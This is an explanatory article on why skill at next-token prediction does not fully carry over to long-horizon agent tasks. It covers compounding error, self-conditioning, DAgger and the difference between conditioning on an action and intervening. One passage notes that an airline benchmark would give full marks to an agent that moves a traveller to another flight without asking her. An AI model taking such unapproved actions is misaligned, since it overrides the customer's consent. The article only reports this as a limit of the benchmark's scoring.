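# Prediction models and action-taking agents: what long tasks require beyond next-step accuracy

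## What it means to predict and what it means to act

A large language model is a neural network first trained to predict the next piece of a text. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking an action, observing the result and choosing the next action, sometimes for thousands of steps. Most current agents have a language model at their centre, so the same network often does both the predicting and the acting. But people measure success at prediction and action differently, and skill at predicting text only partly carries over to acting.

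### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words represented as numbers. Given the tokens so far, a model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses a very large body of existing text. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next in that text.

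The score in this exercise is the loss. It is the average, over all the tokens in the text, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right one:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and T is the number of tokens the model has to predict. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.1 after "I", "like" 0.5 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.02 after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91, and their average, the loss, is 2.30. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. In this example it is 10, so the model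 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

When the loss is calculated with base-2 logarithms, it is in bits and measures how far the model could compress the text. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) measured this compression on news articles from 2026, using openly available models released a year earlier. The standard compression program gzip needed 3.03 bits per byte of text, while the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, needed 0.60. That figure excludes the model itself, which takes up vastly more space than the articles. The result shows that pretraining had taught the model regularities that also hold in text outside its training data.

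The journalists had finished those articles before any model read them, so predictions could not change them. The same is true throughout pretraining. If the text is "I really like chocolate" and a model puts most of its probability on "pizza" after "I really like", its loss goes up at that position, but it still reads "I really like chocolate" at the next one. At every point, the model sees the true text so far, whatever it would have written itself. The established name for this is teacher forcing (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024, *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*).

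A predictor is a system trained and judged on how well it forecasts what comes next in data it did not produce. Its next-step accuracy is how often it gets the next token, answer or action right, given a correct history.

### The loop that makes an agent

To write text with a predictor, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The model's output becomes part of its input, but nothing outside the text changes. An agent also needs a harness, which is software that runs the model's actions, returns the results and controls what information from earlier steps the model can use.

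*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, turns a model's text into actions. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model then generates tokens. If these form a message to the user, the loop stops. Otherwise they form a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a program and its inputs. The harness runs the program, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model only outputs text, and any file it asks to open or record it asks to change is opened or changed by a program that the harness runs.

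An agent is a system that repeatedly observes, acts and observes the result to bring about some outcome. The programmer Simon Willison defines it more briefly as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, which can also use a language model and tools, but in which the model only carries out a sequence of steps that programmers set in advance. In an agent, the model's output determines which step comes next and how many steps there will be.

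Rebooking a cancelled flight is a convenient example because it resembles a well-known test, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). In that test, agents act as an airline's customer-service clerk, with a rulebook, a simulated customer and a database of 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The traveller in this example is invented, but the tool names below come from a later version of the test, as listed in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026). The traveller writes that the airline has cancelled her flight to Chicago tomorrow, gives her booking code and asks for another flight that lands before six.

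1. The model outputs a call to `get_reservation_details` with the booking code. The harness runs it and returns the record: one passenger, one checked bag, flight cancelled.
2. The model calls `search_direct_flight` for the same route and date. Two flights come back. The one that lands at 15:40 is full, and the one that lands at 17:10 has four seats.
3. The model writes to the traveller, offers her the later flight and asks whether to go ahead. She agrees.
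4. The model calls `update_reservation_flights`. The database now holds a new booking, and the harness returns a confirmation. A closing message to the traveller ends the loop.

The message in step 3 is an action, just as the database calls are. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) defines the airline task formally and counts both as actions. It also notes that the database responds by fixed rules, while the simulated customer may answer the same message differently each time. The agent never sees the whole situation, because the other 1,999 reservations and the traveller's unspoken preferences stay hidden unless an action reveals them.

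All of this accumulates in the prompt. By step 4 the model is reading the request, the record, the search results and the traveller's reply. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can use in one call, input and output together. Four steps fit easily, but Bolin points out that an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill the window. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version.

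A policy is the rule that maps what an agent has seen to its next action. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the simulated worlds in which developers train and test agents, writes this as π(a | hₜ), the probability of each possible action a given the history hₜ of every observation, action and reward up to time t. When a language model chooses the agent's actions, the model is the policy. *Agent Lightning* (2025), which presents a system for training such agents, treats all the tokens the model generates in one call as a single action, so a search for flights that takes perhaps thirty next-token predictions counts as one action.

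### Given histories and self-made histories

Suppose the model had searched the wrong date in step 2. Step 3 would have started with a list of useless flights, the traveller would have received a baffling offer, and step 4 would have started with her complaint. When a predictor guesses "pizza" in training, its next prediction is still based on the correct word, "chocolate", from the training text. An agent that searches the wrong date gets no such correction, so its next step starts from the wrong results.

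The central difference between predicting and acting is that a predictor is scored on histories someone else produced, while an agent is scored on the outcome of a history its own actions produced.

The two training objectives show the same thing in symbols. Bachmann and Nagarajan write the predictor's as an average over texts drawn from a fixed collection D:

maximise the average, over texts from D, of Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

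The agent's objective, in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, is the expected return:

maximise the average, over histories that π produces, of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₖ is the reward after step k, and γ is a number that can make later rewards count for less. In the flight example, every reward might be zero except the last, which is 1 if the booking is right. Changing the model under the first objective changes the probabilities it assigns to fixed texts, while under the second it changes which histories occur, including what the database returns and what the traveller writes.

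The objectives also weigh mistakes differently. In a 200-token transcript of a human clerk at work, one token might be the digit that separates flight 417 from flight 418. A model that gives the right digit a probability of 0.5 instead of 1 adds only about 0.0035 to its average loss, but an agent that picks its tokens by the same probabilities books the wrong flight half the time. Conversely, a model that predicts "Certainly" where the clerk wrote "Sure" has a higher loss, though the traveller would get the same seat either way.

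Scoring by outcome leaves out such things. In an example from Anthropic's guidance on testing agents, an agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Yao and colleagues give an attempt at their airline and retail tasks a score of 1 if the final database matches the single correct result and the agent's messages contained any information the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. They acknowledge that an agent can break the rules and still score 1. For example, an agent that skipped step 3 and moved the traveller without asking her could still get full marks, because the scoring doesn't check whether she agreed.

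When a language model makes an error in text it is writing, it continues from a text unlike those it trained on. *Looking beyond the next token*, a 2025 paper on training language models, uses the usual name for this mismatch, exposure bias. A perfect next-token predictor would not have this problem. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. A perfect predictor writing one token at a time would therefore produce texts with exactly the frequencies of its training data. Bachmann and Nagarajan present this argument as the most tempting defence of next-token prediction.

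Even perfect prediction would be less sufficient for an agent than for a model that only writes text. A model that perfectly predicted clerks' transcripts would, at best, rebook flights as well as the clerks did, making the same mistakes equally often. It would do that well only if the transcripts included everything the clerks had acted on. If a clerk had checked a departures board and the transcript didn't record it, the model would give the same confident answer without having checked the board.

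### One network in both roles

The same network can be a predictor or an agent, depending on how it is used. When we give it the recorded session of a human clerk and measure the probability it assigns to the clerk's next database call, we are using it as a predictor. If we then connect it to a harness and a live database, with its parameters unchanged, it serves as a policy. In both cases it computes probabilities for the next token given the text so far. The two uses differ in where that text comes from and what happens to the output.

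In practice, developers alter the model's parameters after pretraining through reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when the attempts containing them score well. The network still outputs probabilities for tokens, but these now partly reflect what scored well in training, as well as what a human author would have written. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, credits this stage with turning language models from passive text generators into decision-making agents. This slightly overstates the stage's role, since a harness can turn a model without such training into an agent, though often a poor one. The survey is right, however, to distinguish training on a single response from training on a long series of decisions, each made with only partial information about the situation.

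Figures from OpenAI suggest that models can get much better at tasks while their predictions barely improve. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, reports the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company held out from training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, calculates that this loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen about seven times faster. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. It concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to models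 that reason at length before answering.

The held-out sample is small, and the models did not all tokenize text the same way, so the exact slope is somewhat uncertain. The broad point still holds, because pretraining loss cannot measure what later training adds. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's counterpart to the OpenAI post, states that the measure does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. Raschka reads the same OpenAI chart more generously and finds that the loss still tracks perceived real-world performance remarkably well. His reading fits 2026 better than the flat years before it. His account of what each part contributes is useful either way: pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness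 lets it apply that knowledge.

A four-step rebooking involves few of the difficulties of acting. Suppose a storm has closed an airport and the agent has to rebook everyone, over several thousand calls. The record of its work will outgrow the context window, so it needs a memory of who has a seat and who has been promised one. It also needs to keep its goal steady, because the original instruction is now thousands of results back and many smaller problems have seemed urgent since. It has to respond to feedback, which is patchy. In the airline test, a payment method missing from the customer's profile produces an error message, but the booking tool accepts a wrong number of paid bags without one. The instruction may also be unclear. "Get everyone home as soon as possible" doesn't specify whether to split up a family of three when the next flight has two seats.

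## How errors grow over a long task

Suppose an agent rebooking passengers after a storm has to make 3,000 tool calls, each with a 99.9% chance of being right. If the calls succeed or fail independently and one wrong call makes the whole job fail, the agent has about a 5% chance of success, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A real agent's chance can be higher than this because it can repair some of its errors, or lower because some errors make further errors more likely.

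### Independent errors

If every step has the same chance p of being right, whatever happened before, the chance of getting t steps right in a row is pᵗ. The step horizon is the number of steps a model can carry out before its chance of a flawless run falls below a set level s. Setting pᴴ equal to s and taking logarithms gives the step horizon H:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Next-step accuracy (p) | Steps at a 50% chance of a flawless run | Steps at a 90% chance |
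|---|---|---|
| 98% | 34 | 5 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

The length of task a model can handle depends heavily on the required success rate. A model with 99% accuracy per step completes a 69-step task half the time, but for it to succeed nine times out of ten, the task can have only about 10 steps.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this formula and conclude, optimistically, that ever-smaller gains in accuracy can keep doubling the length of task a model can do. When errors are rare, the 50% step horizon is close to 0.693/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy adds 35 steps, while going from 99% to 99.9%, a slightly smaller gain, adds 624. A step horizon of 16 requires an accuracy of 95.8%, and the next three doublings require 97.9%, 98.9% and 99.5%. On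 a benchmark of short questions, those gains would look as if progress were slowing.

The formula assumes that p stays the same throughout the task and that the model never repairs an error. Sinha and colleagues make both assumptions only to illustrate the arithmetic, and in their experiments p changed during the task.

### LeCun's argument and the effect of repair

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Meta, used the same arithmetic to argue against language models that generate one token at a time. In slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) wrote that these autoregressive models "are doomed". He described the correct answers as a small part of the tree of all possible token sequences. If each token has a probability e of leaving that part, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer.

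LeCun thought this could not be fixed without a major redesign. The redesign he favours in LeCun (2024), *Objective-Driven AI*, is a system that predicts the results of possible actions and searches for the sequence of actions that best meets an objective. In his slides for a later seminar, LeCun (2025), *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, he adds that the formula assumes independent errors, but keeps the same conclusion.

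In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) calculates that if e, the chance of an error at each token, were 1%, half of all answers would contain an error after about 70 tokens. At 0.1%, it would take about 700. Miranda accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that e is constant, that errors are independent, and that a model never recovers from one.

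It is easy to check whether e is constant, because many current models can answer the same question with more or less reasoning. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. At low effort, Google's Gemini 4 Neon averaged 787 tokens of reasoning and answered 96.9% correctly. At its highest setting, it averaged 9,852 tokens and answered 96.8% correctly. If e were constant, the longer reasoning would have lowered its score to about 67%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved from 79.3% with 32 tokens to 91.7% with 6,340.

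These results make sense because e counts only tokens that leave the part of the tree that leads to correct answers, after which no correct answer is possible. A model that writes "7 × 8 = 54" and then corrects it to 56 has produced a wrong token, but it has not left that part of the tree. Errors that can't be repaired are much rarer than wrong tokens in general, and nothing in the argument shows that their rate stays constant as the answer gets longer.

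If a model makes an error with probability e at each step and repairs a share r of its errors before they do harm, its rate of lasting errors is e(1 − r). With 99% accuracy and 90% of errors repaired, this rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, the same as for a model that is 99.9% accurate and repairs none of its errors. The 50% step horizon rises from 69 to 693 steps.

In this version, the chance of success still shrinks exponentially with the length of the task, because an error that isn't repaired at once is permanent. Miranda suggests a different model, in which the system is either on track or off track and, when off track, has a chance q of recovering at each step. After many steps, the probability of being on track settles at q/(q + e). With e at 1% and q at 10%, that is 91%, however much longer the task runs. Under pᵗ, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps at 99% accuracy is about 0.004%.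 Miranda proposes comparing the two models on language models paired with a verifier, a program that checks each step, but has not reported any measurements.

Which model fits depends on how long the error can be corrected. An agent that searches for flights on the wrong date can search again ten steps later, but one that gives the last seat on tonight's flight to the wrong passenger must fix the mistake before departure. If an agent errs on 1% of steps and 5% of those errors are permanent, the permanent errors alone limit its step horizon to about 1,390, however well it handles the rest.

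LeCun's formula is therefore correct if e is the rate of permanent errors. It shows that this rate must be very low for long tasks, but it doesn't show that a model generating one token at a time can't reach such a rate. Results since 2023 also count against his conclusion. Kelly and colleagues cite AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, and a formal proof fails the check if even one step is invalid. The proof checker helps by identifying failed attempts, which the model can then discard.

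### How one mistake leads to others

In imitation learning, a program learns to act from recordings of an expert. A mistake can put the program in a situation the expert never encountered, where its training is of little use. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the total error can therefore grow with the square of the task's length.

Let ε be the average rate at which the learner's action differs from the expert's in the situations the expert met, and let the loss at each step of the task be between 0 and 1.

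1. Until its first mistake, the learner does what the expert would have done, so it meets the same situations as the expert.
2. The chance that it makes a first mistake somewhere in T steps is therefore at most Tε.
3. After that mistake, ε no longer guarantees anything. At worst, each of the remaining steps, of which there are at most T, costs 1.
4. The expected extra cost compared with the expert is therefore at most Tε × T, or T²ε.

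In a 100-step task with a 0.1% error rate per step, the expected number of mistakes can be as high as 10 when one mistake leads to others, compared with 0.1 if mistakes stayed isolated.

Errors do grow this quickly in some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes an exact formula for one in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. A simple case that fits the formula is a learner that should keep repeating one of two symbols but switches to the other 1% of the time. If it is always given the correct previous symbol, as in teacher forcing, it makes an average of one mistake in 100 steps. If it is given its own previous output, one switch makes every later symbol wrong until a second switch corrects it, and the average rises to about 29 mistakes with the same next-step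 accuracy.

The bound improves if mistakes are recoverable and the learner's error rate is ε in the situations it gets itself into, as well as in the expert's. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most uTε. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and does not depend on T, so the bound grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε.

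Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), obtains a low error rate in the learner's own situations by changing where the training data comes from:

1. Train a policy on recordings of the expert.
2. Let that policy act, and record every situation it gets into, including those that follow its mistakes.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat.

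A human clerk would read the session in which the flight-booking agent searched the wrong date and mark what it should have done next. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the policies has an error rate, in the situations it gets itself into, close to the best any single policy could achieve over all the data. The extra cost then grows in proportion to T. DAgger did better than earlier methods in tests on a racing game, a Super Mario game and handwriting recognition. Its main drawback is that the expert must stay available to label the situations the learner gets into, which is expensive if the expert is a person and each run has thousands of steps.

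Plain imitation can also avoid quadratic growth without further questioning the expert, if the task and the training meet certain conditions. The first condition is a limit on how many points a whole run can lose. In the airline test, an attempt scores 0 or 1 however many steps it takes, so a failure loses at most 1 point. The learner does worse than the expert only if it makes at least one mistake, which has a probability of at most Tε, so the bound is now proportional to T.

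The dependence on T disappears if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner uses one policy for every step, and the expert's policy is among the learner's candidates. The learner can then treat each recorded run as a single example and choose a policy that reproduces all n runs from start to finish. A policy that would deviate from the expert in a share η of runs reproduces all n with probability only (1 − η)ⁿ. With N candidate policies, we can therefore be 1 − δ certain that the chosen one deviates in at most ln(N/δ)/n of new runs. With a million candidates, 1,000 recorded runs and 95% certainty, that is 1.7% of runs, regardless of how many steps each run has.

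Long tasks can break these conditions in practice. Human clerks do not all act alike, and a longer job may involve kinds of decisions that a short one does not, so the learner needs a larger set of candidate policies and more recordings to choose among them. But the result shows that length alone does not make imitation fail.

### Errors in the context

When a language model acting as an agent makes a mistake, the mistake stays in the text it reads and becomes an additional source of error. Sinha and colleagues measured this effect on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge.

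The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running sum and outputs only the new sum. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct outputs are 88 and then 57. The words provide the plan and the dictionary provides all the necessary knowledge, so the model only has to carry out the steps.

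The researchers ran seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, 100 times each. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have stayed above 50% until turn 69.

A second measure, which scored each turn separately, shows why. It counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous sum, even if that sum was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the run went on, so the error rate was rising. When the researchers tested the parts of the task separately, the models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers. They got slowly worse at keeping a running sum of numbers given to them directly, and worse still when they also had to look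 up the numbers.

The rising error rate had two plausible explanations. The models might get worse as the context gets longer, or their own earlier mistakes might affect them. To separate these, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. This changed only the correctness of the history and kept its length the same.

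Both explanations were true. Even with a completely correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, which is an effect of length. This effect was smaller in larger models, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect. But when the researchers put more errors into the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even for these three. They use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its history contains its own earlier mistakes, and making models larger did not reduce it.

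This behaviour is reasonable for a predictor, because if a document contains forty wrong sums, the forty-first is probably wrong too. Sinha and colleagues connect the effect to in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. Larger models are better at this, which may be why increasing model size does not reduce the effect. An agent needs this ability to follow the examples in its instructions, but the same ability also leads it to repeat its own mistakes.

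The thinking versions of Qwen3, which generate reasoning before each answer, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The paper offers two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right rather than produce the most likely continuation of the text. Or it may help that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. The experiment did not test these explanations separately, and it covered only one family of thinking models.

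Reasoning alone was not enough. Gemma3 models that the researchers had merely prompted to think step by step still made more errors after a history with errors in it. Other remedies had mixed results:

- Telling the models to check their previous sum first helped Gemma3 in the early turns, but the extra text filled the context window sooner and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3's thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made new mistakes while checking.
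- Taking a majority vote over several answers at each turn helped only slightly.
- Showing the model only its most recent turns helped considerably. This works for a running sum because the last total is all the model needs, but an agent that forgot which passengers it had already promised seats to would cause new problems.

Reasoning also greatly increased how many steps a model could do in one go. When the researchers gave all the words at once and asked for the total, the best models without reasoning could handle at most about six words at 80% accuracy. With reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 handled 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120. These models date from 2025 and have since been replaced. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one lasting error in 10,000 steps and Claude Sonnet 4's to about one in 2,000. That small difference in reliability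 let GPT-5 handle about five times as many words.

The paper acknowledges the limits of its task. An agent usually has many possible actions, several plans may be equally good, and some steps are much harder than others, but none of this is true of a running sum. Measuring only flawless runs also gives no credit for correcting a mistake, though in many real tasks a correction is all that matters. A network could also, in principle, learn to add a list of numbers in parallel without reasoning step by step, so the researchers repeated the single-turn test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel. They found the same pattern, and without reasoning the models could not multiply even two matrices.

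To see whether self-conditioning also occurs in more realistic work, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that something like it appeared in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on WebShop, which tests shopping, and 48% on ALFWorld, which tests household tasks in a text world. These figures are weaker evidence than the experiment. The researchers looked for agents that kept repeating a mistake, which an agent may do because it read the mistake or because it would have got that step wrong anyway.

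### The "illusion of thinking" dispute

Sinha and colleagues wrote partly in reply to *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. Shojaee's team tested thinking models on puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules, and found that the models eventually failed as the puzzles grew. The team took this as a sign that the models' apparent reasoning was partly an illusion.

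One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. If a model gets 99.9% of moves right and never repairs a mistake, it solves the puzzle with 8 disks (255 moves) 77% of the time and the puzzle with 12 disks (4,095 moves) 2% of the time. The model is equally accurate on each move in both puzzles, but a plot of its success rate against the number of disks looks like a sudden collapse in ability. A sharp fall in the success rate is therefore not enough to show that reasoning has broken down.

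There is also direct evidence that the models had a workable plan. Sinha and colleagues point out that the models followed the correct procedure for many steps before going wrong. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) mention two further findings in *LEAD*. Shojaee and colleagues found that putting the solution strategy in the prompt hardly helped, as one would expect if the models already had it. A reply to their paper reported that the same models could write a short program that outputs the whole solution.

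The best reading is that the puzzles exposed a real weakness in carrying out long procedures, and that the paper's title overstates this finding. Some may still count reliably following a known procedure as part of reasoning, but that disagreement is mostly about how to define the word. The distinction makes little practical difference for an agent with a harness, which can write a program to carry out the procedure and run it.

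Self-conditioning does not fully explain the failures. Shojaee and colleagues tested thinking models, the kind that did not self-condition in the running-sum experiment. But when a model works through a puzzle in one long answer, errors earlier in that answer may still affect it, and that experiment did not test this. Pushkin and Abbé found another cause, involving particular steps.

### Errors that repeat

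If a model's own history causes errors, one option is to remove it. Pushkin and Abbé tried this by splitting a puzzle into single moves. For each move, they called the model afresh and gave it the rules, the solution strategy and the current position, but none of the game's history. This generally worked better than solving the whole puzzle in one answer. Meyerson and colleagues had earlier used a similar method, with a vote over several answers for each move, to complete a million-step Tower of Hanoi without an error.

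The method did much worse on Checkers Jumping. In this puzzle, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty cell by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The solutions are far shorter than those of a large Tower of Hanoi, but the errors are distributed differently. OpenAI's o4-mini had a low error rate on every move of Tower of Hanoi, while on Checkers Jumping it was almost perfect on most moves and wrong more than half the time on a few. Its typical error was to leave out a checker when writing out a long row of identical ones. The difficult moves were mostly different for each model, so they reflect each model's weaknesses more than the puzzle itself.

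Voting cannot fix such moves because it makes systematic errors more frequent. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. A majority of three votes is wrong 65% of the time, a majority of 11 is wrong 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 is wrong 98% of the time. Voting does reduce occasional errors. If the model gets a move wrong only 10% of the time, a majority of 11 votes is wrong 0.03% of the time.

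The results for GPT-5.2 show that the positions of the hard moves can matter more than the length of the task. With voting, the model solved 96% of puzzles with n = 16, which take 288 moves, but none with n = 15, which take 255. No one could have predicted this difference from the average accuracy per step.

Because each call sees only the current position, a wrong position also becomes the starting point for everything that follows, and no later call has any way to find out. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck. Their method, LEAD, restores a little context:

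1. Ask the model for the next move several times. If all the answers agree, accept the move.
2. If they disagree, have the model write out eight moves in a row, starting both from the current position and from the one before it.
3. Discard any sequence that contradicts the moves already made.
4. Take each remaining sequence's answer for the current move, and keep voting until one answer leads by three.

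Starting earlier helps because a model can fail a move when it starts there but get the same move right after making the moves before it. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move in the n = 15 puzzle right only 50% of the time when it started there, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two or three moves earlier. Self-conditioning helps here, since a model that reads several correct steps is more likely to produce another.

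LEAD raised o4-mini's success rate on puzzles with n = 13 from zero with single-move voting to 76%, and GPT-5.2's at n = 15 from zero to 100%. At n = 13, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per attempt with LEAD, or about 36,000 for each of the 195 moves, almost five times as many as with voting. LEAD also accepts a wrong answer without further checks if the model gives it every time in the first step. For the largest puzzles, Pushkin and Abbé had to sample 70 answers per move to make this less likely.

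Humanity's First Exam shows that much newer models also combine occasional and systematic errors. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into 136 families, each with one question and three close variants. They measured accuracy on a single try and also estimated consistency, which is how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers in all. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged only 85.8% on consistency. Small differences between models also became much larger. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 on consistency.

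These scores are still higher than they would be if errors were independent. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. Independent errors would give it a consistency score of 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, but it scored 92.4%. Its failures were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong almost every time, so most families were unaffected. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model failed on every try, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Retrying a failed step would help only with the second half.

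Failure on one question was a poor predictor of failure on its variants. When one of the top 12 models made errors in a family of four questions, it usually made them on just one question and answered the other three correctly every time. An agent's success on one booking is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on a nearly identical one. If hard cases come up at random among many different steps, the chance of avoiding all of them still falls roughly as pᵗ, even though the errors on any one case are far from random.

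The exam's 2% to 4% error rates do not measure how often these models fail at an ordinary step of a task. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had failed, and the models had to answer without tools or a second look. Even individual human testers got only 91% of the original questions right. The pattern of the errors does carry over to agents, as does the finding about which errors more reasoning can fix. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but on visual questions it fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. An agent that misreads a seat map in a screenshot may therefore gain little from thinking longer, and would do better to get the same information from the database.

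## Training on prediction and training on results

An agent's training largely determines how often it makes mistakes and what kind it makes. Developers follow pretraining with reinforcement learning partly because a model that has only learned to imitate text can treat its own guesses as facts, and can fail to learn the one step on which a whole plan depends.

### Why an action is not evidence

Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens that box. A model trains on recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. The expert opens box 1 in half of the recordings and box 2 in the other half, and finds the prize every time.

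In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use this example to show how a perfect predictor can fail when it acts. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 0.5. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts with certainty that the prize is there, and it is always right. But when the model has to choose, it picks a box at random, because the recordings support nothing better. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is in the box it picked, although the true chance is still 0.5.

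The error comes from applying Bayes' rule as if the expert had made the choice:

P(prize in 1 | opens 1) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the chances that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and when it is in box 2. The model chose without knowing where the prize was, so for its own action both chances are 0.5:

P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

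Conditioning on an action means asking where the prize is in cases where the expert opened box 1. Intervening, which causal researchers write as do(), means asking where the prize is when the box is chosen without using what the expert knows, for example by a coin toss. An agent can learn from what it finds in the box, but not from the fact that it chose that box.

A model can keep making this mistake even after a good deal of feedback. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert, who knows which machine is best, plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that imitates the expert starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it conditions on its own choice, the probability that machine 3 is the best rises to 33%,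 because the model treats the choice as evidence of what the expert knows, and that evidence outweighs the loss. If it treats the choice as an intervention, it learns only from the loss, and the probability falls to 8%. In three sample runs of 20 rounds, the model that conditioned on its choices settled on the best machine once and on a worse one twice. The model that treated its choices as interventions played the best machine in at least four of the last five rounds of every run.

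For a language model, the hidden fact is whatever the writer knew but didn't write down, such as what a clerk saw on the departures board. When a model that imitates clerks writes "The 17:10 is on time", that sentence becomes part of its input and looks like a claim from a well-informed writer. The model may then treat it as good evidence that the flight is on time and book a tight connection. Self-conditioning is a similar effect, in which a model's earlier mistakes suggest that the writer is careless.

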